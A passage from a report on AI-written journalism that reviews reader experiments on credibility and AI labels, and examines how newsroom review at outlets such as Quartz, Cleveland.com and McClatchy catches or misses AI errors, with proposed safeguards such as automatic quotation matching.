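|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Expertise | 3.56 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Readability | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.19 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The expertise rating combines words such as "clear", "coherent" and "well-written", so it is closest to what the LMU team measured. Its 95 percent confidence interval rules out a disadvantage of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation for the articles written from the headline and lead. For credibility, a disadvantage of almost a quarter of a standard deviation remains possible. Readers found all three sets equally unexciting on the readability rating, which uses words such as "lively" and "boring".

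The last column matters most for accuracy because ChatGPT had no facts about those events beyond the headline and lead, so anything else it wrote came from general knowledge or guesswork. Readers found the resulting text as credible as the broadcaster's own reports. Gilardi and colleagues measured readers' ratings but not errors, so nobody knows how much of the text was false.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw a human text and an AI text side by side and chose the one that was easier to read. The texts weren't specifically news. Participants chose the human text only about 30 percent of the time. They also tended to assume that machines write badly, which led many of them to mistake the more readable AI text for the human one.

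In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 online participants on whether news texts were written by a person or a machine. Participants answered by placing a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". Six language models, including GPT-4o and several small open models, wrote the machine texts. The average judgement was close to the midpoint for every model and almost the same for texts written by people.

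The comparison with human writing is much weaker than the total number of judgements suggests. Machines wrote about 98 percent of the texts, which leaves about 46 judgements of human text. With so few, the experiment could miss a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because its stated minimum of five texts per participant would make at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the reported total. Readers who can't identify the author may still find one text clearer than another, so the result doesn't establish equal quality.

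These experiments give little evidence that readers find language-model prose worse when they don't know its source. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones. None of the experiments showed similar readers a template story, a language-model story and a journalist's story about the same event, so they can't show whether stories become clearer when newsrooms switch from templates to language models.

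### The effect of an AI label

People are much warier of AI news in surveys than in blind tests. Gilardi and colleagues cite a Swiss survey in which 29 percent of respondents would read news written entirely by AI, 55 percent would read news written with its help, and 84 percent preferred news made without AI. Readers in the blind test saw no difference in quality, so the survey respondents' reluctance probably has other causes, such as distrust of the technology or doubts about who is accountable.

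Experiments can isolate readers' reaction to an AI label by presenting identical texts under different labels. Park and Molla gave 301 people articles on finance, weather and sports and attributed them either to an AI system or to a journalist. The AI label lowered credibility ratings for all three subjects, while its effect on readability ratings depended on the subject. Because a label can change how readable people say the same text is, ratings from people who know whether an AI or a journalist wrote a text are weak evidence about its prose.

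Other experiments found little or no effect. The Tow Center describes a Dutch experiment in which 168 people rated automated sports and finance stories. Naming a computer or a journalist in the byline made no difference to their ratings. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that people judged AI-labelled and human-labelled news articles and social media posts mostly equally credible.

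Two reviews of the literature found that AI authorship slightly reduces credibility on average. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) combined 30 experiments and found no overall effect on how people evaluated the news itself, but a negative effect for social and political topics. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found that the AI label slightly reduced the credibility of both the message and its source.

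The reviews disagree on how a label's effect depends on who wrote the article. James Kotecki of Automated Insights, the company that supplied AP's earnings software, suggested to the Tow Center that a label can "prime readers to look for signs that a robot wrote it". If that were the main reason readers rate labelled articles lower, labels should lower ratings more for machine-written text, which has more such signs. Wang and Huang did find that labels lowered news evaluations more when a machine had written the article, but Kim and colleagues found that they lowered credibility ratings more when a person had written it. The reviews analysed different ratings, so both results could be right, but the second is hard to explain by faults in machine prose.

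The timing of an AI disclosure may matter more than the label itself. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) gives preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. A byline that named AI from the start had no significant effect on ratings of credibility, readability or usefulness. When readers learned only afterwards that AI had been involved, they rated both the article and its source as less credible.

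Gilardi and colleagues also told readers afterwards how the article had been written, and those who learned that AI was involved were more interested in reading on. On a five-point scale, willingness to read the rest of the article averaged 2.48 among people who learned that a journalist had written it, 3.08 for the ChatGPT rewrites and 3.18 for the articles written from a headline and lead. The increase is more than half a standard deviation, larger than any gap in the LMU experiment. Curiosity is the likely reason, because willingness to read AI news in future stayed below 2.5 in every group. The two experiments are compatible, since a person can trust an article less and still want to finish it.

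On this evidence, the safest course for a publisher is to disclose AI use at the start. Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers rarely do so. Graefe and Bohlken had warned that the small penalty for a label could tempt news organisations to leave it out.

### False details and repeated phrases

A reader who sees only the article can't know that the quotation from Riverton's coach in the fourth paragraph was invented. A realistic quotation may even raise the article's rating for liveliness. Credibility scales don't solve this problem. The scale that Gilardi and colleagues used consists of "biased", "fair" and "objective", and readers could rate an article well on all three even if its halftime score was invented.

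Some researchers remove false details before the experiment starts. Loth and colleagues, for example, checked their machine-written texts for factual consistency so that readers would react to the style rather than to hallucinations. That is sensible for a study of style, but the ratings then apply to text that someone has already checked.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) tested whether people could tell true items from fake ones. When the items were AI-written, people correctly identified 75.1 percent of the fakes and 65.8 percent of the true ones. The study concerns disinformation, which readers can usually recognize from the main claim. They would have much less to notice in a council report that was correct except for one wrong date.

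*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 people read AI-generated text while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The recordings for hallucinated words differed from those for other words when readers correctly recognised the hallucination, but not when the error was fluent and plausible enough to go unrecognised. The sample was small and the texts weren't news stories, but the result gives no reason to think that readers sense false details they fail to report.

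Ratings don't reveal omissions either. Someone who had never heard of the striker Alex Morgan could have read ESPN's report on her last match and found it clear, fair and complete.

These experiments also can't measure the effect of repetition, because most participants read only one or two articles. A phrase such as "close encounters of the athletic kind" might amuse a reader who sees it once, but probably not one who sees it repeatedly in local match reports. The Tow Center expected automated news to feel redundant when published on a large scale, and testing that would require following the same readers for months.

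## What newsroom editing catches and misses

Readers seldom notice invented details, so someone has to catch them before publication. Publishers generally answer criticism of AI-written news by saying that a person checks it. Chris Quinn, editor of Cleveland's Plain Dealer and its website Cleveland.com, wrote "We fact-check everything" in a column quoted in the newsletter *AI Didn't Write This*. The newspaper chain McClatchy has said that people review all its AI work before it is published, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. CNET made a similar claim about its machine-written explainers but later had to correct more than half of them.

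What reviewers catch depends largely on how much time they have and how much they already know about the story. Newsrooms that publish many stories differ widely on both.

### How long a check takes

On October 8, 2026, one reporter's byline appeared on at least 52 articles on Quartz, a business news site. The reporter covers subjects from stock markets to the best dog breeds for children. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) put the output at around 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources. Hobson (2026) reported in *Quartz after the obituary* that an AI detector classified two of the reporter's articles as entirely AI-generated and another as mostly AI-generated.

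If the reporter worked an eight-hour day, each article took a little over nine minutes, including the time to choose a subject. The articles would have averaged about 385 words. Reiter and Thomson estimated that an experienced annotator can need 30 minutes to check a 300-word basketball report, and at that rate 20,000 words would take 33 hours. A news editor can work faster, because an annotator also has to classify and correct every mistake. But just reading 20,000 words at 240 words a minute takes nearly an hour and a half, and checking a rewrite means reading the original too.

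The reporter may have worked longer hours, had help or prepared some articles earlier. Hobson also points out that volume alone is weak evidence about accuracy. Nobody appears to have audited the 52 articles for errors, so the calculation gives only an upper limit on how thoroughly they could have been checked.

The business reason seems to be that websites earn less than they used to. Redbrick, a Canadian software company, bought Quartz in 2025 and planned to combine it with a business that makes money from newsletters. Waugh notes that traffic from Google and social media is falling, while newsletters reach readers directly. Quartz's newsletters still appear to contain original journalism. Hobson suggests that cheap web articles might help pay for that journalism, or might ruin the reputation that gives it value.

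Quartz automated some of its news under its previous owner. In early 2025 its AI desk published the same story about Samsung phones twice under different headlines, according to Gizmodo, which once belonged to the same company. An editor who read the two versions separately could have approved both.

Fortune, an American business magazine, gives its main AI user more time per story. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor there, has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, according to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*. He published seven on one busy day in February, an average of more than an hour each, but a story about Disney's new chief executive took ten minutes to get online.

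Lichtenberg sometimes starts by giving Perplexity or NotebookLM a headline and asking for a story. NotebookLM had the lowest error rate of the three tools in the TikTok test, but the tools were given the documents in that test. Lichtenberg then edits the draft, compares it with the original documents and contacts companies for comment. He concedes that magazine fact-checkers are more thorough.

AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20 percent of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025. In *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, Lichtenberg tells Simon and Adami that the tools gather raw material quickly and have pushed him towards more original reporting. He also describes "a lot of hyper-speed checking back and forth between different documents" and says his brain sometimes gets a little tired. He had edited dozens of stories a day before he used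 AI, so the fatigue isn't new.

### When the reporter checks the draft

Cleveland.com is better placed to catch errors, because the person who gathered the facts also checks the draft. In January 2026 it hired an "AI rewrite specialist", Joshua Newman, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' material into stories. Reporters covering four Ohio counties no longer write, according to Slashdot's *Ohio Newspaper Removes Writing From Reporters' Jobs*. Editors review each draft, and the reporter has the final say.

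The site's managers say they want more reporting, not more stories. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) quotes Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, as saying that reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained a day a week in the field. One reporter spent the time at kitchen tables in Lorain County, listening to farmers who feared losing their land to industry.

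Newman and the reporters both check the drafts, and they have found that the software is most likely to make mistakes in quotations. Atassi said that no error had reached publication, but the desk had been running for only about six weeks, and a newsroom can count only the errors that someone has noticed.

In September 2026, Cleveland.com published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. Durbin said she had not written or reviewed any of it and that it used none of her earlier reporting, according to Tobitt. The site removed her name and said in a note that the byline was an error. The story now carries the byline "Cleveland.com Express Desk", which the site uses for work produced with help from AI tools and reviewed by staff.

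The site had promised that reporters would have the final say, but the reporter named on this story had never seen it. Tobitt mentions no false statement in the story itself, and people also put the wrong bylines on articles. Someone may have read the text carefully without checking the byline field.

Even a reporter who reads the draft can miss an error. McClatchy, which owns about 30 newspapers, introduced a "content scaling agent" in early 2026 that uses Anthropic's Claude to rewrite stories its journalists have already published. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how an editor enters the web address of one or more articles and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool then produces a new version of 200 to 1,500 words, which a person must review before publication.

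McClatchy told the union at the Sacramento Bee that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts" and would give journalists more time for original reporting. In April the Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). Reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake.

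The Bee removed the sentence but published no correction. McClatchy's head of local news, Greg Farmer, disputed that it was an error. He said the reviewers had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Either way, the people who knew the story best had approved a sentence that the newspaper took down. They may have recognized every detail in it, which would make it harder to notice one attributed to the wrong person.

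Short summaries take longer to check than their length suggests. TheWrap describes a 212-word McClatchy summary of a story about the weighing scales in Publix supermarkets. The original ran to nearly 1,100 words, so a reviewer had about 1,300 words to read and compare. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried AI on "cheats", which are summaries of about 150 words. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that an error got through despite the safeguards the site set up for the trial.

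Editors who review for accuracy can also approve a dull rewrite. At another McClatchy paper, the News Tribune in Tacoma, the tool rewrote a feature about a man who takes his golden retriever along in a motorcycle sidecar. The Northwest Labor Press, which Phillips reprints in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, called the new version "choppy and charmless". That is a labour newspaper's account of a dispute with an employer, but it describes a real limit of fact-checking, since the rewrite could have been correct in every detail and still have lost what made the original worth reading.

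### Why reviewers miss errors

A human reporter's rough draft usually shows where it needs work. It may have a missing figure, or a clumsy sentence where the reporter wasn't sure what happened. A language model writes "a late interception sealed the victory" as smoothly as it writes "21-14", so an editor can't tell from the prose which claim the Riverton table supports.

An editor can check the score against the table in a few seconds. The table doesn't cover interceptions, so to check that claim the editor has to phone the coach or find a video of the fourth quarter, and may need half an hour. An editor who is short of time may be tempted to accept the claim because it sounds right.

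Office workers have a similar problem with AI documents. Silverchair, a publishing technology company, cites research by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab that found 40 percent of full-time employees had recently received AI work that looked finished but lacked substance. Each case took nearly two hours to fix. An editor with nine minutes for a story can't spend two hours fixing it, so they will either drop it or let it through.

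People also tend to check a machine less when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. If 49 of the last 50 drafts were correct, an editor has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. More accurate models would therefore make fewer errors, but each one could be harder to catch. Simon mentioned a related finding to Lichtenberg, that people can be too quick to accept a model's wording because they think it is better than their own. Lichtenberg replied that he tries to be disciplined, and that his editor considers most of his stories to be at least half Lichtenberg's own work.

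Thomson and Reiter's basketball experiment gives a rough idea of how many errors a careful reader misses. Each annotator missed about one in nine number errors and one in five word errors, assuming that an annotator who disagreed with the other two had always overlooked a real error. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers dropped errors that only one annotator had marked and could not count those that nobody noticed.

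At that rate, a desk that publishes 50 stories a day, with one wrong number in every fifth draft, would still publish about one wrong number a day. A second reader working independently would reduce this to roughly one every eight days. The gain shrinks if each reader relies on the other, which may easily happen when an editor knows the reporter has already approved the text.

Reviewers may also hesitate to object because they fear for their jobs or because they get no page views for a doubtful draft they hold back. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reports that McClatchy executives warned reluctant journalists to accept AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that journalists at the company's Idaho Statesman worried they would fall behind in page views, which managers track, if they kept their names off AI stories.

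The number of reviewers can also fall. In September 2026, McClatchy laid off 10 of the Statesman's 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). One analysis found that up to 20 percent of the articles on the sites of two larger McClatchy papers, the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, were AI-generated.

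### Safeguards and what they catch

A newsroom can reduce the amount that depends on an editor's attention. The table applies several safeguards to the Riverton stories:

| Safeguard | What it would catch or prevent | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Template for data-only items | Invented scorers, crowds and quotations | A wrong score in the feed, or an abandoned match with no rule to cover it |
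| Searching the source for each quotation | "They never stopped believing in each other" | The coach's real words under the captain's name |
| A source passage for every claim | The late interception | A passage that doesn't support the claim, or a missing fact |
| A reporter chooses the main point first | A report that omits the coach's retirement | Errors in the details |

With templates, editors can do most of their checking before any stories exist. A RADAR template produces about 200 local versions, so two hours of testing would come to only 36 seconds a story. Editors have to test unusual cases, such as a town with no accidents or a figure that has doubled, because those versions may not be checked later.

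AP has the most favourable record. Its managers said that automation had reduced errors and that nearly all the remaining ones came from wrongly entered numbers. These are AP's own accounts, and in the Netflix story, correct figures still led to a false headline. A rule that held back any story reporting a very large share-price change would probably have stopped that story.

Bloomberg automated the first step of the same job. According to Lichtenberg, who used to work there, staff could find the earnings per share in a press release in about five seconds, and software did it in a millisecond. The staff's job then became "to back-read the robot and find more information". No person can check a headline that quickly, so the safeguard has to be in the software.

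Quotations are the easiest part of a language model's draft to check automatically, because a quotation should match its source exactly. A simple program could work like this:

1. Find every passage between quotation marks in the draft.
2. Ignore differences in spacing and in the style of the quotation marks.
3. Search the speech, transcript or press release for the same words in the same order.
4. Hold the story if a passage has no match, and show the editor the nearest one.
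5. Show the surrounding text for each match, so that the editor can confirm who was speaking and that the cut hasn't changed the meaning.

This program would have flagged the union leader's words that Perplexity altered and, if the editors had supplied the speech, the false Poilievre quotation in The New York Times. It cannot check quotations from a phone call that nobody recorded, and an automatic transcript may contain the wrong words. It would also miss attribution drift, in which a source's boast becomes a plain statement, because the statement has no quotation marks.

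A stricter rule is to ban quotations taken from AI output, so that reporters have to copy the words themselves from the recording or document. This would have prevented the errors at Ars Technica, but only if the reporter had followed it. Berlingske published invented experts even though it already required a journalist to check AI output.

Rules on AI use also have to reach the right people. In May 2026, soon after the Poilievre correction, The New York Times reminded its freelance contributors not to submit material that AI had generated or modified, but the faulty story was by its Canada bureau chief. The newspaper told Columbia Journalism Review that the reminder was unrelated to the correction.

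Requiring a source passage for every claim shortens the slowest part of checking. An editor who sees "a late interception" with no passage beside it can delete the sentence without phoning anyone. The rule would cut the 200-word Riverton draft to about 50 words, close to the length of the template's report. Reporters can still add what they learned by phone, citing their notes as the source.

None of these checks would detect an omission such as ESPN's failure to mention Alex Morgan's farewell in its report on her last match. Someone who knows the subject can prevent such omissions by writing down the main point before the software drafts anything. Cleveland.com comes close to this when a reporter who attended a meeting supplies the notes, but not when a reporter only forwards a press release.

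Some publishers have handed the checking to software too. A database called Jindex.ai lists about 30 outlets built around AI, according to *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026). At one of them, the Italian site Redazione Zero, programs based on Anthropic and OpenAI models choose the news, and separate AI checkers can block an article. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but doesn't read stories before publication.

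Automated checks can be fast. RuntimeWire, an American site, published a disclosure about OpenAI about six minutes after its founder gave the system a transcript from a security conference. The system compared the transcript with official materials and earlier records, and the founder decided that the story was news. The story appeared three hours before Wired's.

An AI checker can compare any number of drafts with their sources, but it can't phone a coach to confirm a fact. It may also be too lenient, as the rating model seemed to be in the ScoreRAG experiment. As a further precaution, Redazione Zero doesn't cover crime or courts and bans medical advice. These rules keep errors out of the stories where they would probably do the most harm, though they don't make errors less frequent.

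A publisher can also withdraw a promise of human review. In contract talks in the north-western United States, McClatchy sought the right to produce AI stories without human involvement, according to TheWrap. It reached a tentative agreement that requires human involvement when a story relies substantially on a reporter's work. The New York Times has a human review policy, but its managers were reluctant to put it in a union contract because they wanted flexibility as the technology changes.

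### When the alternative is no story

The main argument for automation is that it produces stories nobody would otherwise write. AP planned to have software write up to 15 times as many earnings stories as its reporters had, so it had probably never written about most of the companies' results before. Quinn told The Wall Street Journal that AI lets his newsroom cover Ohio counties it might otherwise ignore, partly by scanning local websites and sending tips to reporters. Patch, a network of local news sites, is developing a tool to summarise town meetings, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

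Gina Chua, who runs a journalism centre at the City University of New York, told Columbia Journalism Review that simple AI stories won't win prizes but can convey information reasonably efficiently, and will do so better if a person looks at them first. Comparing these stories with the work of a good reporter who has a free afternoon is unfair, because many readers would rather have a plain report of a tax increase than none.

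The argument is weaker when the software rewrites existing news. McClatchy's tool reworks articles its own reporters have published, and Quartz's website consists mostly of reworded stories from other outlets. If these rewrites disappeared, readers would lose some convenience but little information. McClatchy argues that different versions reach different audiences. Eric Nelson, an executive there, told staff that some rewrites had done better than the originals, and added that "we need more stories and we need more inventory", a term that in online publishing usually means advertising space.

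McClatchy has also cut original coverage. In September 2026 it laid off its city hall reporters in Miami and Tacoma, among others, Mills Rodrigo reports. The company told a union that inability to pay wages was not the reason for the cuts. But in November, executives told employees that local journalism was no longer a viable business model, according to Editor & Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17 percent in a year and visitors 39 percent. These figures explain why the company wants cheaper stories, but they don't establish whether the AI tool helped or hurt, because many other things changed in the same year.

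Careful checking uses up much of the time that automated writing saves. Suppose a reporter needs an hour to write a 300-word item from a press release, and a language model needs one minute. The newsroom saves 29 minutes if checking the model's draft takes 30 minutes, and 50 if it takes nine. A publisher under financial pressure therefore has a reason to shorten the review, and missed errors harm readers and the people in the story more than the publisher.

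Coverage of neglected places also has fewer outside checks. Other outlets reported the North Carolina Courage's win over San Diego, so the missing farewell was obvious within hours. If software gives the wrong property tax figure for a town with no reporter, there may be no other account to compare it with. Most towns do keep minutes or a recording of their meetings, and a publisher could link each claim in its summary to the matching passage so that residents could check it.
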